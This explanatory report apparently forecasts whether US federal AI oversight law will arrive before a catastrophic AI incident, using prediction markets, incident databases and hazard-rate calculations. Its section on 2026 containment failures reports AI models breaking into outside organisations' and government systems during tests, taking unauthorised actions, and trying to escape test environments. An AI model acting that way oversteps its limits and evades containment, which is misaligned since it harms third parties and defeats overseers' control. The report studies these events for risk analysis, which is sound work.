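The questions about 2025 are the only direct record of forecasts on federal AI law, and every one with a recorded result resolved No. The most carefully defined was RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates*. To count, a law had to impose binding duties specific to AI, such as safety standards, banned uses or a means of enforcement. Executive orders and research funding did not count. The crowd's final forecast was a 1% chance, down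 from about 4% on 1 May 2025, according to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions*. Metaculus' *Will the One Big Beautiful Bill Act contain a 5+ year AI* (2025) shows a similar Metaculus question at 5% in the middle of that year. It was at 1% by November.

Kalshi's contract did worse. In May 2025, Kalshi's *AI regulation becomes federal law this year?* offered Yes at 45 cents, after about $66,000 of trading. Some buyers may have expected the Take It Down Act to count, and in a thin market the asking price can be well above most traders' estimates. By December, Yes cost 1 cent. Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill in 2025?* records that Polymarket's 2025 question also resolved No. According to Struct, that question had 499 traders and about $110,000 of volume.

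Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. For an event that did not happen, a buyer who paid Kalshi's May 2025 asking price, equivalent to a 45% forecast, would score 0.2025. RAND's crowd, which forecast 4%, would score 0.0016, less than a hundredth as much.

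That comparison makes the low forecast look better than it should. All these questions concerned the same Congress in the same year, so together they amount to little more than one test. If the true chance of a law in 2025 had been 20%, the year would still have ended without one four times out of five. Someone who answers 1% to every question about Congress and AI will score very well until a law passes, then very badly on the question that mattered most. The 2025 results are a good reason to distrust a price of 45%, but they can't show whether 5% or 20% was right.

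Forecasts that combine several events are harder to score. In 2025 the State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, predicted that Trump would issue an executive order against state AI laws and that the Supreme Court would strike it down. Trump issued the order that December, but a year later no court had ruled on it, so the forecast was only partly confirmed. Counting it as a success because of the order would ignore the ruling, which was harder to predict.

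Evidence from other subjects is more encouraging. Kalshi's traders correctly expected a Democratic sweep of Congress in November 2026, though that market had far more money in it. In an earlier tournament on long-term risks, superforecasters and subject specialists were about equally accurate on the 38 questions resolved by mid-2025, and both groups clearly beat educated members of the public. Both also underestimated how fast AI would improve. Forecasters who make that mistake may set the chance of AI legislation too low, because two of the main causes of the change in Congress in 2026, Mythos and the Hugging Face breach, came from unexpectedly capable models.

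## How likely is a major AI incident, and which comes first?

An AI incident that crosses California's catastrophe threshold (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage) has perhaps a 5% chance of happening in any given year, though the evidence is consistent with anything from about 1% to 15%. At 5%, Congress has roughly a 60% chance of passing a law designed to meet all five tests before the first such incident. Over the next three years, however, the most likely outcome is that neither happens.

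### What incident databases count

Reports of AI incidents are rising quickly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 362 cases in the AI Incident Database for 2025, up from 233 in 2024. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 108 additions between November 2025 and January 2026. By September the newest case on the database's home page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, was number 1697, so editors had added another 336 in about eight months.

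Case 1697 concerns a former police officer in Costa Mesa, California, who reportedly used a licence-plate reader system to track a woman he was seeing and her romantic partners. The abuse was serious, but it did not involve frontier AI, and more cases like it would not make a billion-dollar cyberattack more likely.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a larger monitor that collects cases automatically from news in many languages. Stanford HAI reports that the monitor's monthly count peaked at 435 incidents in January 2026. But *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) found a peak of 844 in early 2024 using the same monitor, probably because it also counted hazards, meaning events that could have led to harm. Anyone who compared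 the two peaks without noticing this might conclude that AI had become much safer. The OECD points out that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains why such counts cannot measure risk. A count depends on how likely each use of a system is to cause harm, how much people use the system, and how likely anyone is to report the harm. If each use becomes half as likely to cause harm but use triples, the true number of incidents still rises by 50%. If journalists also become twice as likely to report an incident, the recorded number triples.

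Self-driving cars are an exception. California requires companies that test them to report every collision and also has figures for the miles driven, so researchers can calculate the number of collisions per mile. Nobody has comparable figures for frontier AI.

Counts are even less useful for forecasting disasters, because nearly all the cases counted are small. The four years without a disaster since ChatGPT came out in November 2022 only make a very high yearly risk unlikely. Four such years in a row would have a 6% chance if the yearly risk were 50%, but a 52% chance if it were 15% and a 96% chance if it were 1%. Models were also much weaker in the early years, so those years provide little evidence about 2027.

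Near misses would be more informative, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting them in AI. Even with such a system, some could easily be lost. For example, when Gomez and colleagues tested their own rules for deciding which incidents need an international response, an alleged plot to use the poison ricin was among the cases the rules would discard.

### Other containment failures in 2026

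The best public evidence of near misses comes from AI companies that searched their own records after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its Claude models had got into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth, from January. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfigured test environment had left them online. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

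A configuration error let those models reach the internet, but Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also attributes what they did there to their willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. It mentions a separate case in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test and the model took a series of unauthorised actions.

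OpenAI found more cases. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), it apologised because its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation in June, during internal training and evaluation. The models obtained health statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI found no evidence that they had seen patient records. ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026) describes a second case, involving unpublished fire statistics in New South Wales. A week later, Anthropic disclosed that its own agents had meddled with government websites during testing (Moon, *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*, 2026).

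These are only the cases that companies have made public. In late September, Madison Mills of Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes of problematic behaviour. That number partly reflects how much testing the companies do. Anthropic designed one set of tests so that Claude Opus 5.5 could complete the task only by escaping its test environment, and the model tried to escape in 1.5% of runs. At that rate, 200,000 runs would produce 3,000 attempts. Most of the episodes under investigation had caused no known harm outside the companies.

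Reports from outside the laboratories are also increasing. The UK government-funded Loss of Control Observatory recorded more than 300 reports in July, almost double the number in June, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026). The Hugging Face breach became public the same month, so the increase may only reflect people paying more attention.

Breaches without casualties are therefore no longer rare, since at least half a dozen from 2026 are now public. None came close to California's threshold. It is more worrying that the companies noticed them so late. OpenAI discovered the first Australian breach about two months after it happened and did not notify the government until 10 September. Anthropic found its January case in August, so a breach in November 2026 might still be unknown to everyone, even the developer.

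### Forecasts of a catastrophe

Most forecasts of AI disasters are about events far larger than California's threshold. The Forecasting Research Institute has asked its expert panel about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population and, separately, about a smaller harmful event. The smaller event could be many times more likely than the catastrophe.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which panellists answer in several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. The experts estimated that, under business as usual, 18 of 24 types of AI risk each had a more than 10% chance of leading to a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030, for example more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They thought the chance would stay at 10% or more for several of the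 risks even after practical efforts to reduce them.

Those answers are hard to take at face value. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, the chance of at least one would be 85%. Some of the risks overlap, which would lower that figure. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's website, also shows that its definition of a catastrophe included intangible harms such as the collapse of democratic norms. A panellist could expect such a collapse to happen gradually, without any single major incident.

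*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity on a narrower question, the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median estimate was 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a team of leading virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most of the experts didn't expect AI to do that until after 2030, but an OpenAI model had already done it by April 2025.

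Forecasts of human extinction are lower still. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that in March 2026 Metaculus users put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with AI contributing about three percentage points. The table also includes forecasts from the 2022 forecasting tournament on long-term risks. The table's last column spreads each forecast evenly over the years it covers.

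| Source | Event | Who answered | Forecast | Yearly equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi study | Catastrophe from one type of AI risk, 2025–2030 | 272 experts | Above 10% for 18 of 24 risks | Above 2.1% for each |
| Biorisk study | Human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | 46 experts | 0.3% a year, or 1.5% with expert-level AI | The same |
| 2022 tournament | AI kills over 10% of humanity by 2100 | Superforecasters | 2.1% | 0.03% |
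| 2022 tournament | The same | AI specialists | 12% | 0.16% |
| Metaculus | AI causes extinction or near-extinction by 2100 | Site users | About 3% | 0.04% |

The forecasts vary widely partly because they cover different events, but even for the same event, the forecasts of the tournament's two groups differed by a factor of nearly six.

The prediction-site question *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* comes much closer to California's threshold. It requires $1 billion of damage from a single event and counts each death as $10 million, so 100 deaths would be enough. The event must be a direct result of an advanced AI's actions and must be one that would not have happened without them. But the crash of an airliner with an AI pilot would qualify, even if the AI had no connection to any frontier developer. A probability taken from this question would therefore overstate the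 chance of a frontier AI disaster.

### The sceptics' case

Sceptics can point out that the containment failures of 2026 did little damage. Most happened in cybersecurity tests for which the developers had removed the models' usual safeguards. According to Axios, some people at OpenAI regard the Hugging Face breach as a one-off. Security researchers say simple fixes would prevent parts of it from happening again.

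A dangerous ability doesn't cause a disaster by itself. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that organisations adopt AI slowly where mistakes are costly, which gives people time to find and correct failures. A hospital or power company will not hand over control to a model just because it scores well on a test. Defenders can also use AI to find and repair security holes before attackers find them.

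The sceptics' best experimental evidence comes from biology. In a 2024 RAND study, teams posing as attackers planned a biological attack, some with a language model and some with only the internet. Judges found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. OpenAI ran a similar trial that year with 50 biologists and 50 students. Those who could use GPT-4 gave slightly more accurate answers, but the difference could have been chance.

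Both of those studies tested planning, which may be easier than the lab work itself. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) put 153 novices in a real laboratory and randomly gave about half of them access to AI models. Only four people in the AI group (5.2%) finished a core set of tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the group that had only the internet. If models that do very well on written biology tests barely help beginners in the lab, forecasts that rely on those tests may be far too pessimistic.

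However, only nine people in the trial finished, so it could easily have missed a real benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The researchers' best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the data were also compatible with no benefit or with more than twice the success rate. The trial also provides little evidence about people who already have some training, who may be better at using the advice.

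Models have also improved a great deal since the trial ended in August 2025. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as able to give serious help with known types of biological and chemical weapon. In November, it judged that its stronger Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold for new types of weapon. Anthropic's assessment doesn't prove that a beginner could now succeed in a laboratory. Only a new trial with current models could show that. Until then, the 2025 result is a reason to keep the biological part of the estimate low, but not to drop it.

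### A rough yearly estimate

Cyberattacks are the easiest place to start because billion-dollar attacks already happen without autonomous AI. By common estimates, there have been at least four since the start of 2017, or about 0.4 a year: WannaCry and NotPetya that year, and the attacks on the American payments processor Change Healthcare in 2024 and the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover in 2025.

Few such attacks would meet California's definition, because people usually direct them, and a court might not treat lost sales as lost property. If one attack in ten qualified in the next few years, the rate would be about 4% a year. Adding one percentage point for biological weapons and other dangers brings the total to about 5%. The total would be about 1% if only one attack in fifty qualified and the other dangers were negligible, and close to 15% if one in three qualified.

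These shares are guesses, and they assume the number of very large attacks stays the same, although AI could make them more common by giving ordinary criminals the skills of experts. A mass-casualty event is less likely, because even very expensive cyberattacks rarely kill anyone. A reasonable guess is that an event killing at least 100 people has a 2% chance of happening each year.

### How to compare the two risks

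To work out which event comes first, one needs the hazard rate of each, its chance per unit of time while it has not yet happened. Yearly chances cannot simply be added together, since two events with a 60% chance each would give 120%. Hazard rates can be added, so the first step is to convert. If an event has a yearly chance *p* and the risk is constant through the year, its hazard rate is

h = −ln(1 − p)

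where ln is the natural logarithm. A yearly chance of 10% becomes a hazard rate of 0.105, and 25% becomes 0.288. For small chances the two numbers are almost the same.

Call the hazard rate of oversight h_o and that of an incident h_i. If both are constant and neither event affects the other, the chance that oversight comes first is

h_o / (h_o + h_i)

If oversight is three times as likely as an incident at every moment, it has a 75% chance of coming first. The formula assumes no time limit. Over a period of T years, the chance that neither event happens is e^(−(h_o + h_i)T), and the remaining probability is split between oversight coming first and an incident coming first in the ratio h_o to h_i.

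Here is an illustrative example, with round numbers that are not estimates. Suppose oversight has a 25% chance each year and a major incident has a 10% chance. Oversight eventually comes first with a probability of 0.288 / (0.288 + 0.105), or 73%. Within three years, the chances are 51% that oversight comes first, 19% that an incident does and 31% that neither has happened. (They add up to 101% because of rounding.)

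An 18-month delay between passing a law and bringing it into force would nearly halve the chance that oversight comes first. If the 25% refers to passing the law, and the law takes effect 18 months later, as most of the SAFE AI draft would, it has to pass in the first 18 months to be in force within three years. The chance that it does so before any incident is 33%, and the chance of no incident during the following 18 months is 85%. Multiplying the two gives a 28% chance that the law is in force before an incident, compared with a 51% chance that it passes before one.

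### Results with other inputs

The table repeats the calculation with figures closer to the evidence. "Law" means a federal law that would meet all five tests once in force, and "incident" means one that crosses California's threshold. The last column includes the 18-month delay.

| Case | Yearly chance of law | Yearly chance of incident | Law eventually first | Law first within 3 years | Incident first within 3 years | Neither within 3 years | Law in force within 3 years, no incident before |
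|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative example | 25% | 10% | 73% | 51% | 19% | 31% | 28% |
| Favourable | 15% | 1% | 94% | 38% | 2% | 60% | 21% |
| Middle | 8% | 5% | 62% | 21% | 13% | 67% | 10% |
| Unfavourable | 4% | 15% | 20% | 9% | 36% | 54% | 4% |

The 8% in the middle case comes from the estimate of a 16% chance that Congress passes a law with the power to stop a model by the end of 2028. The 4% comes from an August 2025 Metaculus forecast of a 10% chance of a formal federal veto by the end of 2027. The 15% is close to the 14% a year implied by the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's forecast of a 50% chance of a restricted release by 2030. For an American law, 15% is optimistic, although a president who favoured regulation might make it realistic after January 2029.

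The chance that the law eventually comes first ranges from 20% to 94%, so the formula's precision is misleading. Most of the uncertainty comes from the incident rate. If the law's annual chance stays at 8%, raising the annual chance of an incident from 1% to 15% lowers the law's chance of coming first from 89% to 34%. In the middle case, where an incident that kills at least 100 people has a 2% chance each year, the law has an 80% chance of coming first.

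The definition of oversight matters just as much. The Illinois audits are due to start on 1 January 2028 and have about an 80% chance of starting on time. If the risk of a major incident is 5% a year, the chance of one before that date is also about 5%, so the chance that the audits start on time without one is about 76%. Even at a 15% yearly risk, it would be 67%. We can therefore be fairly confident that oversight will come first if compulsory audits count as oversight, but not if oversight must include the power to stop a model.

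Constant rates are also a simplification. The chance of a law depends on Congress's calendar and will change when a new president takes office. The chance of an incident may rise as models improve. At a steady 5% a year, the chance of an incident within three years is 14% if no law passes first. If the hazard rate started at that level and doubled every year, the chance would be 40%.

### When one event affects the other

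The formula also assumes that incidents and oversight are independent, but a smaller incident can speed up legislation. The hypothetical attack on hospitals that raised the chance of a binding law from 23% to 44% would slightly more than double that law's hazard rate. If the rate for a law with the power to stop a model doubled too, the probability in the middle case would rise from 62% to 76%.

But such an attack would also be evidence that a disaster was more likely than people had thought. If the estimated hazard rate of a major incident doubled as well, the chance of the law coming first would return to 62%, and both events would probably come sooner. A warning improves the odds of the law coming first only if it raises the chance of a law by a larger factor than it raises the estimated chance of a disaster. The July breach may not have done so, since it probably added only a few percentage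 points to the chance of a binding law while revealing a new kind of danger.

Rapid progress in AI could similarly raise both rates. A more capable model can do more damage and can frighten legislators, as Anthropic's Mythos did in the spring of 2026.

Oversight can also prevent incidents. Once a law is fully in force, this can't change which comes first, because the order is already settled, but partial measures can lower the incident rate while Congress debates. If the White House accord or the Illinois audits cut the hazard rate of a major incident by a quarter, the chance that oversight comes first would rise from 62% to 68% in the middle case. But these measures could also reduce the pressure on Congress to act. If the chance of a law fell by a quarter as well, the gain would disappear, although a major incident would still be less likely each year.

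How much the order matters depends on how well oversight prevents incidents. A constant 5% yearly risk gives a 40% chance of a major incident over ten years. If oversight halved the hazard rate from the start, the chance would be 23%. If oversight had no effect, the chance would still be 40% even if oversight came first.

### Why market prices overstate the chance that law comes first

A prediction market on AI legislation pays out whenever a qualifying law passes before the deadline, including when Congress passes it in response to a disaster. The price therefore covers two different outcomes:

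chance of a law = chance of a law first + chance of an incident first and a law afterwards

In the illustrative example, if incidents have no effect on Congress, the chance of a law within three years is 58%. That includes a 51% chance that the law passes before any incident and a 7% chance that it passes after one.

The gap widens if major incidents prompt legislation. Suppose an incident raised the yearly chance of a law from 25% to 75%. A law would then have a 66% chance of passing within three years, and a well-informed market would price the contract at about 66 cents. But the law would have only a 51% chance of coming first. The other 15 percentage points would come from laws passed after the first incident. A trader who became more convinced that Congress responds to incidents would bid the price up, even though oversight had become no more likely to come first.

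The same problem affects the 16% estimate behind the middle case, because it includes laws that Congress might pass after a major incident. At 5% a year, the chance of a major incident by the end of 2028 is about 10%. If a third of such incidents led to a law before that date, about three of the 16 percentage points would come from laws passed after an incident. Removing them lowers the chance that the law eventually comes first from 62% to about 57%.
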